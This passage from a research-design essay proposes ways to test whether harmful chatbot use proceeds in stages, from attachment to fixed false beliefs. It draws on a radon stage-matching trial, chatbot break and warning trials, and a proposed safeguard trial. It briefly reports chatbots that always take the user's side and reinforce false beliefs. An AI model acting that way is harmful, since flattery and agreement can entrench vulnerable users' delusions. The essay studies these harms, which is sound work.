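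At the assumed rate, 2,000 donors would be expected to include 0.2 cases of severe harm a year, so this design can't test the last step. It could test the first step, from ordinary use to attachment, particularly among users of companion apps, where attachment is more common. If the predicted order didn't hold even for that step, a larger study would need a different theory to test.

### Matching harmed users with heavy users

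Researchers could recruit the comparison group that the 19 logs lack. SPIRALS, a Stanford-led project, has an open call for people with harmful chatbot experiences and accepts their transcripts. For each person who responds, researchers could look for three people who started using the same chatbot in the same month and wrote about as much in their first few weeks, but came to no harm.

Matching on total use would be a mistake. If attachment makes people write more, heavy users chosen as matches will tend to be attached too, which will hide part of the difference the study is meant to find. Researchers also have to compare the same stretch of time. If a man came to harm in week 30, his three matches' logs should stop at week 30 too, because a longer log gives attachment more chances to appear. Coders should not see the final crisis, because it would reveal who had been harmed.

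Suppose 80 of 100 harmed users had become attached by the cut-off date, compared with 120 of 300 matched users. The odds ratio would be 6, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 10. The logs of the 20 harmed users who had not become attached by then would be worth reading closely, since they might refute the strong claim. This design would probably be the best value among the cheaper ones, because it includes severe harm and needs only a few hundred logs.

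This design can't show how often attachment leads to harm, because the researchers choose how many people are in each group. The two groups may also differ in their reasons for taking part. Someone who blames a chatbot for a breakdown has a strong motive to donate every message, while a contented user may leave out the embarrassing ones. Paying both groups and asking for complete downloads would reduce this difference.

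### Sudden changes to a chatbot

Companies sometimes change or withdraw a chatbot for all users at once, on a date unrelated to any one user's condition. *Me and My Bot* (2026) describes how Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, and began restoring it within weeks.

If affection from the chatbot drives only the move to attachment, removing it should reduce new attachments but not the rate of new false beliefs among people who are already attached. If a single feedback loop drives the whole process, both should fall. Either way, any decline should reverse when the feature is restored, which would help rule out a seasonal change or a burst of bad publicity. Users of an app that didn't change could serve as a comparison.

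But the loss itself causes harm. After the Replika change, some users described grief and betrayal, and moderators of its Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention resources. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts about such endings and found that people who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to undo it. These people may write more messages than before, which gives every marker more chances to appear. A rise in distress after the change would therefore be weak evidence about stages, and new false beliefs would be a better outcome to measure.

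Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s allows a cleaner comparison. It removed access for people just under 18 but not for those just over 18, and the two groups should otherwise be similar. Researchers could survey both groups to compare their later wellbeing. However, they would have no Character.AI messages from the younger group after the ban, and some of that group will have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot.

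## Experiments that match help to a person's supposed stage

Logs can show whether attachment usually comes before a false belief, but they are weak evidence about whether each step from one stage to the next has its own causes, because lonely or sleepless users differ from other people in many ways. An experiment can test for separate causes more directly. If there are stages, help designed for one stage should work better for people at that stage than for people at other stages. If people differ only in severity, the help that works best for one group should usually work best for the others too.

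The simplest version needs two groups of people and two kinds of help. Researchers give each kind to a random half of each group, so some people receive help that matches their stage and others don't.

### Two videos about radon

*Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change* (Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues, 1998) used this design in an experiment on home radon testing in Columbus, Ohio. The final sample was 1,897 homeowners who had heard of radon but had never tested for it. They all first watched a six-minute video of basic facts. Afterwards, 29% were undecided about testing and 71% had decided to test.

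The researchers then randomly assigned people in both groups to one of four conditions. Some received a five-minute video about the high radon levels in local homes. Others received a five-minute video on how to choose, buy and use a test kit, with an order form for kits starting at $7. A third set received both videos, and the rest received neither. Interviewers phoned nine to ten weeks later to ask what people had done. If people said they had tested, the interviewers asked them about the kit.

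| Group and outcome | Neither video | Risk video | How-to video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided: decided to test, or ordered a test | 18.8% | 41.7% | 36.4% | 54.5% |
| Undecided: ordered a test | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Had decided: ordered a test | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

The risk video helped mainly undecided people. The how-to video on its own moved an extra 18% of undecided people forward and an extra 25% of those who had already decided. When a treatment's effect depends on the group, as it did here, this is called an interaction. The interaction between stage and the risk video was very unlikely to be due to chance (F = 18.5, p < 0.0001). The interaction between stage and the how-to video was weaker (F = 5.9, p < 0.02).

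The radon study is much better evidence for stages than a trial showing that a tailored programme works. The reviews of stage-based smoking programmes found that such a programme may do well because it is longer or more personal. In the radon study, both groups received the same videos. A better-made video would have had an advantage in both groups, so quality alone can't explain why the risk video worked in only one.

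*A Computerized Lifestyle Application to Promote Multiple Health Behaviors at the Workplace* reported better results for stage-matched help, but its comparison group received only educational information. The paper therefore calls for fully balanced trials of matched and mismatched help.

### What a single scale could still explain

The radon results are less clear about whether the *best* video depends on the stage. Among undecided people, the risk video beat the how-to video by only five percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to 17. When the outcome is ordering a test, the how-to video did better in both groups.

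A stage theorist can fairly reply that undecided people must decide before they order anything, so deciding is the right outcome to measure for them. But then the trial measures mostly a stated decision in the undecided group and an action in the other. Perhaps information about risk simply changes what people tell an interviewer.

Part of the pattern would also appear if people differed only in their position on a single scale of readiness. Suppose people order a test once they reach 70 points. Undecided people are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and people who have decided are spread evenly from 50 to 70. A video that adds 12 points to everyone's score will lead 5% of the first group and 60% of the second to order, which is a large interaction without any stages.

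The risk video is harder to fit into this account. On a simple scale, if it moved undecided people about as much as the how-to video did, it should also have moved everyone else about as much. But it hardly affected whether people who had already decided to test ordered a test. Prior knowledge of the risk doesn't seem to explain this, because Weinstein and colleagues found that the video raised both groups' estimates of their risk by similar amounts.

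The researchers also tested the idea of two successive moves by multiplying the success rates for each move. With the how-to video, 36.4% of undecided people made at least the first move, and 32.5% of people who had already decided went on to order. The product is 11.8%, close to the 10.1% of undecided people who actually ordered. For both videos together, the predicted rate was 19.5% and the actual rate was 18.7%.

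The same calculation works for the risk video alone (4.3% predicted, 3.5% observed) but not for people who received neither video. For that group, it predicts that 1.5%, or about two people, would order a test, whereas 5.1%, or seven people, did. Although seven is a small number, these people acted with the least prompting, and some may have gone straight from indecision to ordering.

Weinstein and colleagues say they have not proved that people pass through distinct stages. They did not test how many stages there are or whether people go through them in order. A continuous equation could still fit, but it would have to be complicated, with some influences becoming more important and others less important as people came closer to acting.

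### Trials of breaks and warnings

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, among recent trials of chatbot breaks and warnings, to comparing users at different points. It randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day break. The benefit was greater for people with older accounts (p = 0.02), but it did not depend on daily time spent with AI.

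This is weak evidence about whether stages exist. Someone may have had an account for three years and used it only for recipes, and 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Everyone also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users. The trial tested only one kind of help, so it couldn't show whether the best kind changes from stage to stage. A benefit that grows with account age would also be expected if people differed only along a single scale, without stages.

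*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less. It did not reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment did not compare people by severity or length of use, but the result is a good reason not to judge a safeguard by what users think of the chatbot afterwards.

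*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that flags doubtful chatbot replies during a conversation. For 45 users, the tool recorded its flags but hid them in the first week, then showed them in the second. Of these users, 44 said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Users asked for sources, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of the hidden flags and 10.8% of the visible ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since everyone saw the flags in the second week, the study can't separate their effect from the passage of time.

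The users' ratings suggest that warnings about attachment may be the least welcome. Of the six most-rated kinds of flag, only those about the chatbot seeming human were rated "unhelpful" more often than "helpful" (53 to 39). A user who is in love with a chatbot might be even less receptive.

Companies already offer versions of these safeguards. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions in August 2025, and OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appear. If OpenAI randomized their timing, it could learn whether the reminders help some users more than others. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May 2026, that lets adult users name someone the company may notify if it becomes concerned about the user.

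### A safeguard trial for chatbot users

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* attributes the lack of good experiments on dependence partly to the difficulty of manipulating long-term use. A trial that matches help to a person's supposed stage avoids this difficulty because researchers vary the help and don't need to manipulate the person's past use.

The trial would have an early group, who are attached to a chatbot but have no fixed false belief, and a later group, who have a fixed false belief. It would use the same definitions as the log study. Within each group, researchers would randomly choose which of three kinds of help each user is offered first:

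| Help | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Reality check | A review of the most important claim in their recent chats, by a person and an AI model from another company |
| Usage break | A three-day pause, announced a day ahead, which the user can end at any time |
| Contact prompt | A suggestion to call or message someone the user named on joining the trial |

Each kind of help has to follow the same procedure in both groups, just as the radon videos were identical. After eight weeks, everyone could receive the other two kinds.

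Everyone would keep full crisis protection throughout, including during a break, and that protection has to include more than a telephone number. Moore and colleagues found that many of their 19 users went through repeated crises while messaging the chatbot, and concluded that referring people to crisis lines may not be effective for everyone. A clinician should therefore speak to each person in the later group before assignment. Anyone who needs urgent care would get it immediately instead of a randomly chosen option, and the researchers would still include their outcomes in the analysis.

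Breaks may also distress users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider Character.AI's ban on minors a much-needed step, but they report that some users experienced it as "absolute hell". The pause should therefore be short and voluntary. An independent board should be able to stop any of the three options if people offered it do worse.

The researchers would have to specify in advance which help matches each stage. Under one plausible stage theory, loneliness keeps people attached to the chatbot in the early stage, while lost sleep and the chatbot's constant agreement sustain a false belief in the later one. If that theory is right, the contact prompt should work best in the early group and the break in the later group.

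The main test should compare the contact prompt with the break. Finding that the reality check works early and fails late would be weaker evidence for stages, because the later group consists of people who have already restated a belief after meeting a contradiction. A reality check is another contradiction, so its failure in that group would partly follow from the definition, whether or not stages exist.

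The experiment must measure the same outcome in both groups, unlike the radon study. Eight weeks later, interviewers who don't know which help a person received could judge whether chatbot use is still disrupting the person's sleep, work or relationships.

Suppose 50% of the early group are free of such disruption after the contact prompt and 40% after the break, while in the later group the figures are 25% and 35%. With 500 users per option in each group, or 3,000 in all, the trial would have about an 83% chance of confirming both differences. If a fifth of users dropped out, it would need to recruit 3,750.

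Researchers would need a company's cooperation to find participants. If 0.15% of weekly users are attached to ChatGPT, as OpenAI's estimate suggests, researchers would have to screen 1.25 million users to recruit 1,875 people for the early group, or 5 million if only a quarter agreed to take part.

If a fifth of the people in each group belonged in the other, the ten-point leads would shrink to six points, and the trial would need almost three times as many users to detect them. Trained readers should therefore confirm each person's state before assignment.

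### Results that would count against stages

The percentages in this table are invented. They show the share of users who are free of disruption after eight weeks.

| Result | Early group: contact prompt, break | Later group: contact prompt, break | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best option changes | 50%, 40% | 25%, 35% | Supports stages |
| The same option is best, with a smaller lead | 50%, 40% | 35%, 30% | Counts against stages, since a single scale can explain it |
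| The same option is best, with an equal lead | 50%, 40% | 35%, 25% | Counts against stages |
| The options do equally well | 45%, 45% | 30%, 30% | Counts against stages, if at least one option is known to work |

The last row needs its condition because the three kinds of help would also do equally well if none of them worked. Adding a fourth set of users who received only the ordinary safeguards would show whether this was the case. Giving users no extra help would be acceptable in the early group, where many people are content and in no danger, but hard to justify for people with a fixed false belief.

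A reasonable rule is that the theory fails if the 95% confidence interval for either predicted lead is entirely below six points. With 500 users per option, an exact tie would be enough for the theory to fail. Defenders could reply, perhaps correctly, that the researchers had chosen the wrong help for that stage, but they would then have to say which help does match it and test that.

Even if the best option changes between groups, a complicated continuous relationship could still explain it. Researchers could check for this by measuring how attached each person in the early group is. If the contact prompt's advantage shrinks steadily as attachment increases, its value probably changes gradually. An advantage that stays the same throughout the early group but reverses in the later one would be better evidence for a boundary between stages.

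The two groups might also contain different kinds of people. A man who believes he has revolutionised physics may never have been attached to his chatbot. If so, we can't infer from his need for a break what attached users will need later. The researchers should repeat the comparison using only people in the later group whose logs show an earlier attachment.

Weinstein and colleagues describe a stricter test as the gold standard, in which researchers give people the same treatments in different sequences and see whether the sequence the theory recommends works best. To run this test, researchers would offer a random half of the attached users the contact prompt first, then a break if they later formed a false belief. They would offer the other half the break first, then the contact prompt if they later formed a false belief. But if 2% of 1,500 attached users formed such a belief within a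 year, only 30 people would reach the second step.
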